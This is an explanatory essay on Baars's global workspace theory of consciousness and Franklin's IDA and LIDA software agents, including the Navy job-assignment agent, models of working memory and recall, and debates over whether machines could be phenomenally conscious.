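# Stan Franklin and Bernard Baars on Global Workspace Theory as a Computational Account of Consciousness

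## 1988–2002: a theory of consciousness and the software agents built on it

Global workspace theory (GWT) is a psychological theory of consciousness that Bernard Baars developed in the 1980s. He proposed that a mental content is conscious when it wins a competition for a small shared memory, the global workspace, and so becomes available to many unconscious specialist processes at once. Stan Franklin, at the University of Memphis, built software based on the theory. He first designed IDA (Intelligent Distribution Agent) to assign US Navy sailors to new jobs, and later built LIDA, a broader model of human cognition. The two men published together from 2003, mostly about what consciousness does and sometimes about whether a machine that did the same things would feel anything. Experiments and running programs can provide evidence about what consciousness does, but it is much less clear what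 evidence could bear on whether a machine feels.

Baars, born in Amsterdam in 1946, trained as a psychologist of language and studied human error, including slips of the tongue, at Stony Brook University. Errors are a useful introduction to his work on consciousness. Someone who dresses for work on a holiday, for example, performs every movement correctly and has lost track only of the purpose. Franklin (1931–2023) began as a mathematician working in topology, where he introduced the concept of a sequential space, then moved into computer science and later cognitive science.

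### A narrow stream in a very large brain

Baars (1988), in *A cognitive theory of consciousness*, started from the question of why so large a brain can be conscious of so little at once. By the estimate he used, the cortex alone has about 55 billion neurons, and most of what they do at any moment is unconscious. Yet when two stories are played at once, one to each ear, a person can follow only one. A person can also keep only about seven unrelated items in mind, or about four without rehearsal. Baars (1997), in *In the Theatre of Consciousness*, pointed out that a cheap calculator holds more numbers than that.

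Baars needed a way to tell conscious events from unconscious ones. His working test was accurate report. A person counts as conscious of an event if they say so immediately afterwards and an experimenter can check that the report is right. An experiment that George Sperling published in 1960 shows why the checking matters. Sperling flashed a grid of letters for a fraction of a second. People insisted that they had seen all the letters but could name only three or four, so most of their claim went unverified. He then marked a single position just after the letters had disappeared, and people could name the letter there, whichever position he chose. Evidently, they had briefly had access to the whole grid.

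Baars made the test strict on purpose, because he preferred to miss some real experiences rather than count false ones. It misses dreams, vague feelings, and the experience of someone too absorbed in a film to comment on it. He expected a better measure, perhaps a brain signal, to eventually replace people's reports.

This test let Baars treat consciousness as a variable. The nervous system still represents a steady sound that someone has stopped noticing, and it briefly represents the meaning of an ambiguous word that does not fit the sentence. The conscious counterparts of these unconscious representations are the sound when it began and the meaning that does fit. Baars called the comparison of such pairs contrastive analysis. One weakness of the method is that researchers must always infer the unconscious half of a pair from behaviour, and in 1988 psychologists still disputed that inference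 for masked words and unattended speech. Another is that a pair can differ in more than consciousness, since a word too faint to see is also a weaker stimulus. Baars responded by collecting many kinds of pair and requiring a single theory to fit them all.

### The blackboard and the theatre

Baars took the theory's basic design from artificial intelligence. In the 1970s Raj Reddy, Lee Erman, Allen Newell and others built Hearsay, a program for recognising speech. It had separate modules for areas such as sounds, vocabulary and syntax, with none in charge of the others. Each module wrote its guesses in a shared memory called the "blackboard", where any other module could read them and support or oppose them. Hearsay could recognise almost 1,000 words from any male speaker in a normally noisy room, which was good for its day.

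Baars illustrated the advantage with the rhyme "I scream, you scream, we all scream for ice cream". The same sequence of sounds begins and ends the rhyme, and the sound alone doesn't determine how to divide it into words. A syntax specialist predicts a subject and a verb at the start, which favours "I scream", and a noun after "for", which favours "ice cream".

Newell's group had not connected any of this with consciousness. Baars did so by treating the message on the blackboard as conscious and the specialists that read it as unconscious. Sending the winning content to all the specialists is called the broadcast. Baars then went through his contrasts and found that such a system would produce them.

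| Conscious processes | Unconscious specialists | Why a blackboard system gives this pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Slow and prone to error | Fast and accurate at their own tasks | A message needs at least the tacit consent of many specialists |
| Wide range of contents, which a person can relate to one another | Narrow range, little contact with one another | Many specialists can post messages, and any other may respond |
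| Consistent: an ambiguous drawing looks one way at a time | Can hold contradictory readings together | A message that meets strong opposition does not stay up |
| One after another, with small capacity | Many at once, with very large joint capacity | There is room for only one consistent message |

So the narrowness is the trade-off for reaching every specialist. Hearsay's later history also fit Baars's theory. Its builders improved the sound module until it could do the work without the other modules, then replaced them all with a simpler program, Harpy. Baars saw the same pattern in human skill. A learner has to attend to every part of a new task, but with practice a single specialist takes over and the task drops out of consciousness.

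In 1997 Baars recast the theory as a theatre. The stage is working memory, which holds and manipulates a few items for seconds, as when someone rehearses a telephone number. Attention is a spotlight, and only what it lights is fully conscious. The audience, in the dark, is made up of specialist processes, each of which uses whatever it can from the performance. Directors and scene-setters work out of sight. Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne had already attacked the "Cartesian theatre", the idea of a single point in the brain where experience comes together. Baars agreed that there is no such point and denied that his theory needs one. His reply seems right, because his audience contains no inner spectator whose own consciousness would need explaining. But the theatre metaphor does not help explain why a message that reaches such an audience should feel like anything.

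The people backstage stand for contexts, the theory's third component alongside the specialists and the workspace. A context is a lasting alliance of specialists that shapes conscious contents without itself being conscious. For example, the word "set" means something different after "tennis" than after "tools", and the reader does nothing to change the meaning. A goal context is directed at a future result, and Baars equated it with an intention. His main example is having a word on the tip of the tongue. The search crowds out other thoughts and the searcher rejects wrong words at once, so a detailed representation of the missing word must be active, even though it has no colour, pitch or location. He could also use goal contexts to explain tasks that outlast one conscious moment. Someone multiplying 12 by 24 may be conscious of the problem, then of 48, 240 and 288 in turn, but of little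 of the work in between. Baars and Franklin (2003) also treated motives and emotions as goal contexts, and executive functions as hierarchies of goal contexts.

Baars never thought broadcast alone was enough for consciousness, and by the end of the 1988 book he had five necessary conditions. A conscious content must be broadcast to the whole system, be internally consistent, and be informative, meaning that other processes have to adapt to it. This is why a sound fades from consciousness once it is predictable. A self-system must also have access to the content, and the content may have to take a perceptual or image-like form for some minimum time, roughly 50 to 250 milliseconds. In a 2011 preface, Baars complained that many discussions of GWT "deal with only one-fifth of the theory".

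For years the evidence for the theory was indirect. Brain imaging improved it, and by 2002 Baars could list more than a dozen studies in which conscious events were accompanied by wider or stronger brain activity than matched unconscious ones. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, for instance, showed people written words, some clearly visible and some hidden by a mask shown immediately afterward. The hidden words activated mainly visual cortex, while the visible ones also activated parietal and frontal areas. This result supports the theory's claim that conscious contents are broadcast widely in the brain, but it doesn't settle the question, because the wider activity could also come after consciousness, as part of preparing to report the word.

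### From seminar notices to Navy jobs

Baars ended his book by calling for explicit models, which he said should not be very difficult to build because blackboard programs already existed. His claim was reasonable, since he had written the theory in terms of processes, messages, activation levels and a small shared memory, each of which has an obvious counterpart in code.

Franklin soon had several of the counterparts running. *Virtual Mattie* (Franklin, Graesser and colleagues, 1996) described an agent for a university department, designed to gather details of next week's seminars from the organisers by e-mail, write the announcement and send it to a mailing list without supervision. The agent used codelets, small programs that each do one simple task, such as checking for new mail or moving a speaker's name into the right slot. The term comes from Copycat, an analogy-making program by Douglas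 Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell. The slots served as a structured blackboard that any codelet could read. The paper does not mention Baars. Franklin seems to have adopted small specialists and a shared memory for engineering reasons, before he wrote about the theory.

Franklin's "Global Workspace Agents" came out in 1997, in the same journal issue as Baars's theatre article. A successor agent called Conscious Mattie followed, and in 1999 Franklin and the psychologist Art Graesser described its design as an implementation of GWT. In a University of Memphis dissertation, *Realizing "Consciousness" In Software Agents*, Bogner claims the first design and implementation of Baars's theory and adds a reusable framework for building more such agents.

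In these agents, codelets play the role of the theory's unconscious specialists. Some are attention codelets, each looking for one kind of content, usually something new or problematic. When an attention codelet finds a match, it forms a coalition with the codelets that carry the relevant information, and the coalition competes for the broadcast. The winning coalition's content goes to every codelet in the system, and those that can use it respond.

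IDA was the large-scale attempt at such a software agent. The Navy employed some 280 people, called detailers, to find each sailor a new post at the end of a tour of duty. A detailer had to follow about sixty policies, fill the jobs that needed filling, keep moving costs low and, as far as possible, please the sailor. In *An Autonomous Software Agent for Navy Personnel Work*, Franklin (2003) described how IDA did this work for one group, aircraft technicians.

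An exchange usually starts with an e-mail in which a sailor gives a name, a social security number and a pay grade, and perhaps asks for a particular base. Codelets pick out these items from surface features of the text. They need no full grammatical analysis, because there are only a few dozen kinds of message. IDA fetches the sailor's record, searches the open jobs for a short list, and scores each one:

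$$F(\text{job}, \text{sailor}) = \sum_i w_i\, f_i(\text{job}, \text{sailor})$$

Each function $f_i$ measures suitability on one issue, such as moving costs or sea duty after shore duty, and the weight $w_i$ gives that issue's importance. The arithmetic is standard operations research. What is peculiar to IDA is the route: an attention codelet brings each value to the broadcast, and the codelets that respond write the next one. IDA also draws up a timetable of leave, travel and any training, and adds one to a "gap" for every month by which the arrival date misses the job's window. (Franklin and Baars later made a general unit of this round of sensing, interpreting, broadcasting and acting, the cognitive cycle.)

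Baars had built into GWT William James's idea that a conscious idea of an action leads to the action unless an opposing idea comes up. IDA chooses a job in this way. An attention codelet with its own preferences, such as a strong one for low moving costs, proposes a job by winning the broadcast. A timekeeper codelet then waits, and IDA offers the job if no other codelet wins the broadcast with an objection or a rival proposal before time runs out. To keep two codelets from trading the same proposals forever, each repetition carries less activation and the timekeeper shortens the wait. The sailor may refuse and ask for something else, which starts the process again. A negotiation may take half a dozen messages, and if it fails IDA assigns a post.

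Two years into the five-year project, the Navy changed course and asked for a system that would give each of more than 300,000 sailors an agent. IDA therefore never dealt online with sailors who wanted a new post. Franklin's group tested it with human detailers playing the sailors. By his account, IDA could do everything a detailer does except write the final orders, but he gave no figures for how often its choices matched theirs. Franklin, Baars and colleagues later wrote in *The Role of Consciousness in Memory* (2005) that IDA "performs a real-world personnel task for the US Navy", although by Franklin's earlier account it had performed that task only with detailers in the role of sailors.

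Even a complete success would have been hard to credit to GWT. IDA's long-term memory, its scoring of jobs and its rules for choosing actions come from other researchers' work, and Franklin's 2003 paper describes no comparison with a version that lacks the broadcast. IDA shows that someone can turn Baars's theory into a working program for a fairly complicated office job. Other evidence is needed to show whether the broadcast helped the program work, or whether human brains do anything similar.

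### "Conscious" in quotation marks

The Memphis group called its programs "conscious" software agents and kept the quotation marks. The word can refer to functional consciousness, which is the role that conscious contents play in a system whether or not anything is felt, or to phenomenal consciousness, which is felt experience. IDA has at least some of the mechanisms that Baars prescribed for the functional role. Around 2001, in *"Conscious" Software Agents*, Franklin asked whether IDA was also sentient and left the question open. He conceded that IDA had no self, though he thought one could be added, and suggested that the program could be made to report its "experiences".

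Neither remark does much to settle whether IDA felt anything. Access by a self-system is one of the five conditions Baars listed in 1988, so IDA fell short of his list whether or not it was sentient. It also took in only strings of characters, which fits poorly with the condition about perceptual form. Accurate report works as a test in people because researchers already know that people have experiences and need only find out which events they experienced. A programmer could have IDA print the content of every broadcast with perfect accuracy, but an observer would learn only what had been broadcast, not whether IDA had experienced it.

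Baars brought to the collaboration the experimental literature on conscious and unconscious processing and, by then, some supporting evidence from brain imaging. Franklin brought a software design, in which every step had to be specified in enough detail to run. A programmer therefore had to resolve a difficulty that Baars had called the Threshold Paradox: a message needs the support of many specialists to enter the workspace, but it recruits them by broadcast, which happens only after it has entered. In IDA, the attention codelet gathers supporters before the competition for the workspace begins, so its coalition already has some backing when it competes. Brains may solve this differently.

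## 2003–2007: conscious moments in working memory and recall

In *How conscious experience and working memory interact* (2003), Baars and Franklin used the design of the Navy agent to explain how a person keeps a telephone number in mind. They built on the standard account of working memory, which the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed in 1974. In that account, a phonological loop holds sounds and renews them by silent repetition, a visuospatial sketchpad holds images, and a central executive directs both. Baddeley later added an episodic buffer, which combines the contents of the loop and sketchpad with material from long-term memory. Psychologists can test these parts fairly directly, for example by asking someone to repeat digits silently or to answer a question from a mental picture. But the model did not specify what consciousness contributes.

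### Present or needed?

Baars and Franklin began by observing that people can accurately report everything active in working memory: the item they took in, the rehearsal, a mental image, the recall, their own response and even an intention to recall something. People cannot report the detailed processes in between, such as how the brain searched for the item. Because accurate report is also the usual test of consciousness, Baars and Franklin thought the overlap between consciousness and the active parts of working memory was not a coincidence. In their view, conscious contents recruit the unconscious routines that carry out the detailed processes.

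Baars had relied on the same observation in *Consciousness and Self in the Brain* (1997), an online seminar he led with Katherine McGovern. The seminar text added that anything outside working memory is automatic or in long-term memory, and therefore unreportable and unconscious. *Understanding Consciousness & The Brain*, a 2003 summary of GWT, went further by including "there is no evidence for unconscious access to working memory" among the theory's claims.

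Reportability shows that consciousness is present during these operations, but not that they need it. The overlap may also come partly from the measure, because a person has to hold an item in working memory long enough to find the words to report it. Items in working memory would then tend to be reportable whether or not consciousness helped to keep them there. The word "active" is also a problem, because Baars and Franklin treat the parts of the process that people cannot report, such as memory search, as unconscious support. If every unreportable operation is classed as support, no experiment could find an active operation that is unconscious.

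Contrastive analysis would give a better test by having people do the same memory task on a conscious item and on a matched unconscious one. Baars had argued in *The conscious access hypothesis* (2002) that researchers could by then make such comparisons for perception, but he and Franklin reported none for working memory. They instead proposed a detailed mechanism for what consciousness could contribute if it is needed.

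### The nine steps of a cycle

Baars and Franklin conjectured that a cognitive cycle like IDA's lies behind much of human thinking. They divided it into nine steps:

1. Codelets pick out features of the input and activate matching concepts in a network. Activation spreads between linked concepts until the network settles, and the most active concepts give the input its meaning.
2. This interpreted input, the percept, enters short-lived buffers for sounds, images and other kinds of information.
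3. The contents of the buffers act as cues. They automatically bring back related material from long-term memory and from transient episodic memory, a store of recent events that fades over hours.
4. Attention codelets look over all this material, form coalitions and compete. The losers' content stays in the buffers for a while and can influence how IDA interprets the next ambiguous input.
5. The winning coalition broadcasts its content to every codelet. A copy goes into transient episodic memory.
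6. Behaviour codelets, which carry out actions, respond if the broadcast contains information they can use.
7. Some of them set up a plan suited to the situation, or add details to a plan already in place. These plans are the program's version of Baars's goal contexts.
8. IDA chooses a single action, which depends on its goals, the situation and the links between possible actions.
9. The codelets for that action carry it out, in the outside world or internally. At least one more codelet watches for the result and tries to bring any failure to consciousness.

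Only the broadcast in step 5 is conscious. The codelets that perceive and compete before it are unconscious, and so are those that plan and act after it. A person becomes conscious of an action's result only by perceiving it on a later cycle. Cycles can overlap, but only one can broadcast at a time, so conscious events occur in a single sequence.

In Baddeley's terms, the buffers of step 2 include the stores of the phonological loop and the sketchpad. Together with the memories that arrive in step 3, they roughly match the episodic buffer. (IDA's own "working memory" module contains only the buffers.) Steps 4–9 do the work of the central executive. This is an improvement in one respect, because a competition, a broadcast and a choice among plans can explain control without a little manager inside the head. But the mapping also makes the broadcast part of executive control, so any task that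 uses the whole cycle requires a broadcast by definition. The mapping therefore isn't evidence that human working memory requires one.

In the design, when actions are well practised, the codelets for one action directly trigger those for the next, skipping steps 1–5. If IDA has no suitable plan at step 7, the design calls for it to build one over many cycles.

Baars and Franklin also hypothesised that the broadcast corresponds to phenomenal consciousness. Two years later, in *The Role of Consciousness in Memory*, Franklin and colleagues made the weaker claim that the broadcast is necessary for the conscious experiences reported in scientific studies. The account of working memory does not depend on either claim, because recruiting codelets involves only functional consciousness.

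### A telephone number and a doorknob

Suppose an experimenter shows someone a seven-digit telephone number and asks them to remember it for thirty seconds. On the first cycle the person recognises the digits and the request, whose sound, appearance and meaning enter the buffers. Long-term memory probably contributes nothing unless the number is familiar. An attention codelet brings the number and the request to consciousness, and the broadcast leaves a copy in transient episodic memory. Behaviour codelets then set up a plan for the task, and the person says "yes".

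On the next cycle the person hears their own "yes", which cues recall of the number from transient episodic memory, and the two become conscious together. This broadcast recruits a plan for rehearsal, and codelets produce the number in inner speech. The person has to perceive this inner speech, much as they perceived the spoken "yes", before it can become conscious. On the third cycle it enters the phonological loop, wins the competition and becomes conscious. The broadcast stores the number again and prompts another round of inner speech. This repeats until the thirty seconds are up, when the person says the number aloud using a slightly different action from the same plan.

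On this account, each repetition during rehearsal has to pass through consciousness. It is less clear why anyone would need to rehearse. The first broadcast stores a new telephone number in transient episodic memory, which lasts for hours, yet a distracted person can forget the number within seconds. One possible explanation is that this memory blurs similar events, as Franklin and colleagues later wrote, and strings of digits are easy to confuse. Baars and Franklin did not work out how quickly an unrehearsed number would be forgotten.

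They treated mental imagery in the same way. An experimenter asks someone to picture their front door and say whether the doorknob is on the left or the right. The question brings back an image of the door, and both become conscious. The broadcast recruits codelets that focus on the doorknob and note its position, and another broadcast makes the more detailed image conscious. Other codelets then compose and speak the answer. The person becomes conscious of the spoken answer only when they hear it. Someone who wanted to give a wrong answer would need extra cycles to consider the planned reply first.

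Baars and Franklin reported no run in which IDA rehearsed digits or pictured a door, and they compared neither analysis with measurements of human performance. They invited readers to pay attention to their own experience of the tasks, but this is a weak check because eight of the nine steps are unconscious. A quantitative model would have to predict, say, how recall falls as the number gets longer. In *An architectural model of conscious and unconscious brain functions* (2007), Baars and Franklin still described the account as qualitative, although they also wrote that it generates testable predictions.

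### Learning from each broadcast

The 2005 paper extended the cycle from holding information to learning it. Franklin and colleagues stated eight hypotheses, two of which restate the cognitive cycle and the broadcast as claims about people. They also hypothesised that people have a transient episodic memory, which a conscious event must pass through to reach long-term memory, and a perceptual memory for recognising things that is separate from their memory for facts. They proposed that reinforcement shapes skills through conscious events over several cycles, and that significant learning in general depends on consciousness. The remaining hypotheses were that attention and retrieval each have an automatic form, which fits within one cycle, and a voluntary form, which takes many.

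Each broadcast updates memory as well as recruiting codelets. In perceptual memory, a concept gains strength every time it appears in a broadcast, and strong concepts fade more slowly than weak ones. Someone who shakes hands with a stranger at a party may be conscious of that person for only a dozen cycles and fail to recognise them a few weeks later. By the paper's estimate, a ten-minute conversation would bring the stranger to consciousness about three thousand times, which is enough for recognition.

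IDA stores events in sparse distributed memory, a design by Pentti Kanerva. The program represents an event as a string of 1,000 bits and writes it to about 1,000 storage locations out of roughly a million. Each location has a counter for every bit, which goes up for a 1 and down for a 0. To recall the event, the program reads the locations near the cue and takes a majority vote on each bit. It can then use the result as a new cue and repeat until the result stops changing. An inexact cue can therefore retrieve an event, but similar events share locations, so their details get mixed.

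Franklin and colleagues used this blurring to explain why a driver may remember almost nothing of a routine trip. They proposed that the driver was conscious of the road, but that one stretch merged with another in memory. They may be right, but the explanation makes the theory harder to test. If a report shows that someone was conscious, and a missing report shows only that they forgot, it is hard to say what would count as unconscious performance. Baars's requirement that people report an event immediately reduces this problem but does not remove it.

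The evidence that learning needs consciousness is mostly that conscious stimuli have larger effects than subliminal ones. People can recognise most of 10,000 pictures after seeing each for five seconds, while subliminal stimuli have small effects that do not last nearly as long. But subliminal stimuli are usually weaker too, so the difference may not be due to consciousness, a problem that Baars's contrasts share. Implicit learning is harder to reconcile with the claim, because people who study strings of letters can pick up the grammar behind them without being aware of its rules. Franklin and colleagues pointed out that people are conscious of the strings themselves, but admitted that the model could not yet adequately explain how people learn the rules. They had designed the mechanism for learning skills but had not yet programmed it.

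### Deliberate and spontaneous recall

Automatic retrieval happens in step 3 of every cycle. Deliberate recall adds a conscious goal, which supplies fresh cues over many cycles. Franklin and colleagues applied this to a memory test that the psychologist Larry Jacoby developed to separate conscious from unconscious influences. People study a list of about twenty words, such as "motive", and later have to complete "mot" with a word that was not on the list. They still give listed words more often than chance would predict.

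In the model, the fragment brings back "motive" from memory, and an attention codelet proposes it. If the person also remembers that the word was on the list, another codelet objects, and "motel" may win instead. Otherwise, no codelet objects and the person says "motive". IDA used the same routine of proposals and objections to choose jobs. The model explains why people make this kind of error, but it doesn't predict how often. Franklin and colleagues acknowledged that, at a general level, their analyses supported explanations that psychologists already held. They saw the added mechanism as the value of their work.

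In *How deliberate, spontaneous and unwanted memories emerge in a computational model* (2007), Baars, Franklin and Ramamurthy discussed memories that people recall without trying. Some are welcome or at least tolerable, such as the childhood scenes that the taste of a madeleine brought back to Marcel Proust's narrator. Others are unwanted, such as memories of a traumatic event or a tune that keeps returning. Studies that monitor people's thoughts suggest that spontaneous recall is the norm in everyday life.

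The nine-step cycle fits this finding well. Every cycle retrieves associations whether or not the person wants them, and an attention codelet may bring one to consciousness because it is emotional or surprising. A memory can therefore win the competition for consciousness even when it conflicts with the person's goals. Similarly, when Daniel Wegner asked people in experiments not to think about white bears, unwanted thoughts of them came to mind.

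Baars and colleagues wrote that all three kinds of recall "emerge directly from the original model", with no added constructs. They pointed to IDA's simulation of trained human expertise as a working demonstration, but such expertise is very different from a traumatic flashback. The simulation gives some reason to think that the mechanisms can support complex work, but very little reason to think that they produce intrusive memories as often as people have them, or in the same circumstances.

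### Working memory without awareness

In *Working memory without consciousness* (2011), David Soto, Teemu Mäntylä and Juha Silvanto made the kind of comparison that was missing in 2003. They flashed a tilted pattern of stripes and masked it. After a delay, participants judged which way a new pattern was tilted relative to the one they had to remember. Participants did better than chance even when they said they had not seen the original pattern.

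At face value, this contradicts the claim that nothing unconscious has access to working memory. However, the stripes may not have been truly invisible, because people may say they saw nothing when they had a faint glimpse. IDA's design could also partly explain the result. Content that loses the competition stays in the buffers for seconds and can affect how the system interprets later input, so an unconscious trace could influence a guess. But the design doesn't obviously explain how someone could deliberately manipulate an item that was never broadcast.

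Darinka Trübutschek, Dehaene and colleagues tested this possibility in *Probing the limits of activity-silent non-conscious working memory* (2019). People saw a target briefly and had to report where it would be after a mental rotation. They beat chance even for targets they said they had not seen. But brain recordings made during the rotation showed signs that they had brought the location, or a guess at it, back to consciousness. Trübutschek and colleagues concluded that unconscious storage is passive and that people must bring what they have stored back to consciousness to work on it. This result supports Baars and Franklin's view that the active operations of working memory involve consciousness, but it doesn't rule out that people can store an item for a few seconds without being conscious of it. The support is indirect because it depends on treating certain patterns of brain activity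 as signs of consciousness.

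## 2009: the claim that consciousness is computational

In 2009 Baars and Franklin published *Consciousness is computational* in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*. They argued, more narrowly than the title suggests, that biological algorithms carry out the functions of consciousness and that similar algorithms on a machine may produce machine consciousness.

The first part of the claim concerns only functional consciousness. If it is right, a programmer could write down the steps by which a brain recruits help with a problem, or learns from an event, and run them on other hardware. The second part is weaker, since it holds only that this "may" produce consciousness. The claim in the title also requires assuming that consciousness consists entirely of its functions, so that anything that performs them also has experiences. Fitz (2025) makes this stronger claim explicitly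 in *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, where he treats consciousness as a functional property that does not depend on what a system is made of. In a survey of the field, Gamez (2008) distinguished machines with the cognitive characteristics or the architecture associated with consciousness from machines that actually feel. LIDA was an attempt to reproduce the characteristics and the architecture.

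Franklin, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2007), in *LIDA*, had already argued that the broadcast solves the practical problem of finding which of a system's thousands of specialists can help in a new situation, when this can't be determined in advance. A program can use this solution whether or not it feels anything.

### What LIDA adds to IDA

LIDA, short for Learning IDA, keeps the nine-step cycle and groups the steps into three phases: understanding (steps 1–3), attention (steps 4 and 5) and action (steps 6–9). (LIDA's module called the "workspace" is not the global workspace. It holds preconscious material, from which attention codelets select content for the competition.)

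The main addition is learning. Programmers supplied most of IDA's knowledge about sailors and jobs, whereas the group designed LIDA to acquire its own. As in the 2005 account, LIDA learns from each broadcast. Its procedural memory, which stores skills, consists of schemes, each combining an action with the context in which it applies and its expected result. LIDA starts with bare actions, comparable to the control of single muscle groups, and learns more complex schemes through experience.

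Feelings and emotions motivate LIDA's actions and affect how much it learns. Up to a point, a stronger feeling leaves a stronger memory. Franklin's group expected a robot with this design to go through a developmental period, as a human infant does.

The group also changed its claim about learning. In 2005 Franklin and colleagues had proposed that significant learning depends on consciousness. The 2007 paper instead assumed that conscious awareness is sufficient for learning. This is easier to defend, because the experiment with 10,000 pictures supports it and people have also recalled school material after 50 years. But it also allows for unconscious learning, so it gives less support to the idea that consciousness has a special function in learning.

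In 2009, much of LIDA was still a design that had not been implemented. The 2007 paper called it a "working model" but described LIDA-controlled robots and their development as still to come. It was IDA that had performed the Navy task, and IDA lacked most of the learning that gives LIDA its name.

### Four ways to choose an action

Baars and Franklin distinguished four kinds of action choice, all of which occur in driving.

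| Kind of choice | How the model makes it | Example in driving |
|---|---|---|
| Volitional | Possible actions become conscious, and the agent settles on one | Deciding whether to leave the motorway to avoid a traffic jam |
| Consciously mediated | A broadcast presents the situation, and an unconscious process picks the action | Slowing down on seeing brake lights ahead |
| Automatized | One practised action triggers the next, with no broadcast in between | Making the small steering movements that keep the car in its lane |
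| Alarm-driven | A perception triggers an action before the competition for consciousness | Braking for a child in the road and realising it only afterwards |

In consciously mediated choice, the driver is conscious of the brake lights but not of how the model selects the response. Behaviours gain activation from the surroundings, feelings and other internal states. The model selects the most active behaviour that is possible at that moment, provided its activation is above a threshold. So consciousness usually supplies the information for the choice, and the system then chooses unconsciously.

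The model still supervises automatized actions to some extent. If a driver turns the wheel and the car slides on ice, the driver can become conscious of the failure. The model then temporarily suspends the automatic links between actions, and conscious control returns.

These categories fit ordinary experience well, but a researcher who finds an action that needed no consciousness can always call it automatized or alarm-driven after the fact. A real test would have to use the amount of practice or the urgency of the situation to predict which actions people can perform without consciousness.

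Volitional choice uses the routine of proposals and objections that IDA used to pick jobs. Suppose a thirsty person thinks of drinking orange juice. In the model, an attention codelet acting as a proposer brings this idea to consciousness, and a timekeeper codelet then starts a timer. If nothing interferes before the time runs out, the idea becomes a goal, and the system selects the actions for fetching and pouring the juice.

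An objector may win a broadcast first with the thought that the juice is too sweet, which stops the timer. A supporter may answer that the juice is cold and the carton is already open, which helps the proposal return for another try. Or a different proposer may suggest water, and the timekeeper starts timing that idea instead.

An idea is accepted if no objection arrives before a timer runs out, so acceptance depends on how fast objections arrive and how long the timer runs. If haste shortens the timer, for example, people in a hurry should accept their first idea more often. A version of the model with a fixed timer could make this prediction numerical.

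### From accurate report to experience

None of these mechanisms requires the thirst or the sweetness to feel like anything. Baars and Franklin regarded accurate report as necessary but not sufficient for considering a machine conscious. Even a talking thermometer can report the temperature accurately. How a machine produces the report must also count, and they looked for something like the cognitive cycle behind it.

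The claim that the ability to report is necessary for consciousness is more doubtful. A LIDA robot without language could complete every phase of the cycle without being able to report anything. An animal can report by pressing a lever, but only after training, and it would be odd to think that the training made it conscious.

Baars and Franklin were not consistent about subjective experience. In their 2003 paper on working memory they hypothesised that the broadcast corresponds to phenomenal consciousness, and the 2007 LIDA paper repeated this hypothesis for humans. Franklin had earlier left open whether IDA was sentient. In *IDA: A Conscious Artifact?* (2003) he suggested that software agents and robots would become so capable and communicative that people would simply assume they were conscious, after which "the issue of machine consciousness will no longer be relevant".

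He may be right about what people will assume, but they could be wrong, and the question of whether a machine is conscious would remain open even if everyone stopped asking it. In *Can a Machine Be Conscious?*, Harnad (2003) thought that a robot with all of a person's behavioural abilities probably could feel, but argued that nobody could ever be sure of this or explain how the robot could feel.

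In 2008 Franklin, Baars and their University of Memphis colleague Uma Ramamurthy published two short pieces, *A Phenomenally Conscious Robot?* and *Quod Erat Demonstrandum*, in the same issue of an American Philosophical Association newsletter. *Computational Theories of Consciousness* (2009), a University at Buffalo course bibliography, lists the philosopher Gilbert Harman and the roboticist Antonio Chella among the issue's other contributors.

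The three returned to the subject with Sidney D'Mello in a companion to the 2009 paper, *Evolutionary pressures for perceptual stability and self as guides to machine consciousness*. One of its starting points was the neuroscientist Björn Merker's argument that the need for a stable world in which to act had driven the evolution of consciousness. When an animal turns its head, for example, the image on its retina moves, but the animal perceives a world that stays still. Franklin had already explored what this argument might mean for artificial agents in *Evolutionary pressures and a stable world for animals and robots*. The companion paper proposed that a stable perceptual world could be a step towards phenomenal consciousness in a robot. This gives engineers something definite to build, though image stabilisation also gives a video camera a steady picture without seeming to bring it any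 closer to feeling anything.

The companion paper also argued that mammals share many of the features that go with consciousness in people, which suggests that all mammals are conscious. Franklin and his colleagues then asked why artificial systems that process information in much the same way should not be conscious too. They repeated Franklin's forecast about public opinion more cautiously, writing that humans "may eventually" build such machines. In a 2011 paper with Tamas Madl, Baars and Franklin claimed only functional consciousness for their agents.

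### Does function settle the matter?

William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, objected to the argument from mammals in *Franklin quotes* (2009), his course notes at the University at Buffalo. He wrote that the argument assumes phenomenal consciousness is functional, not physical. The neuroscientist Walter Freeman, for example, attributed phenomenal consciousness to neuropil, which LIDA lacks. Neuropil is the dense tangle of nerve fibres and supporting cells between the cell bodies of the brain's grey matter.

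The objection exposes a gap in the argument. Mammals have similar brain tissue as well as similar ways of processing information, so comparing them cannot show which of the two produces experience. Franklin and his colleagues extended the conclusion to machines that share only the information processing with mammals.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the best reply in *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024). Their argument requires only a law of nature in our world, not in every conceivable world, under which whatever has the right functional organisation is also conscious. They add that a main attraction of GWT is that it explains consciousness by the high-level organisation of information processing, so it would be odd if the conditions for consciousness differed between brains and machines, or if a neuron-by-neuron simulation of a brain failed to meet them.

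A thought experiment by David Chalmers supports the same view. He imagined replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person would go on behaving and reporting as before, so it is hard to believe that their experience would fade without their noticing.

These arguments make it reasonable to think that function is what matters, but they provide no direct evidence for such a law. They also support the case for consciousness in LIDA less than in a simulated brain, because Chalmers's chips preserve the role of every neuron, while LIDA copies only the brain's large-scale organisation. Someone could accept that a perfect simulation of a brain would be conscious and still doubt that a few modules and a broadcast are enough.

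In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Anil Seth developed the physical side of the dispute by arguing that computation may not be sufficient for consciousness, which he thinks probably depends on being alive. The same program can run on different hardware, but a brain's activity constantly changes the tissue that carries it out, so it may be impossible to separate what the brain does from what it is made of. Seth also connects experience with keeping a living body within the limits it needs to survive. If he is right, a simulated brain might produce no more experience than a simulated storm produces rain. His case is also indirect, since nobody has shown that life is necessary, but it shows how much the second part of Baars and Franklin's claim depends on the word "may".

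### The theory applied to current AI

Researchers who apply GWT to current AI usually state the functional assumption at the start, as Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues did in their 2023 report, *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*. They drew a list of indicators from six scientific theories, according to Scientific American's *If AI Becomes Conscious, Here’s How We Can Tell*. Simon and Long (2023) argued in *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious* that researchers can check AI systems for such indicators with scientific rigour.

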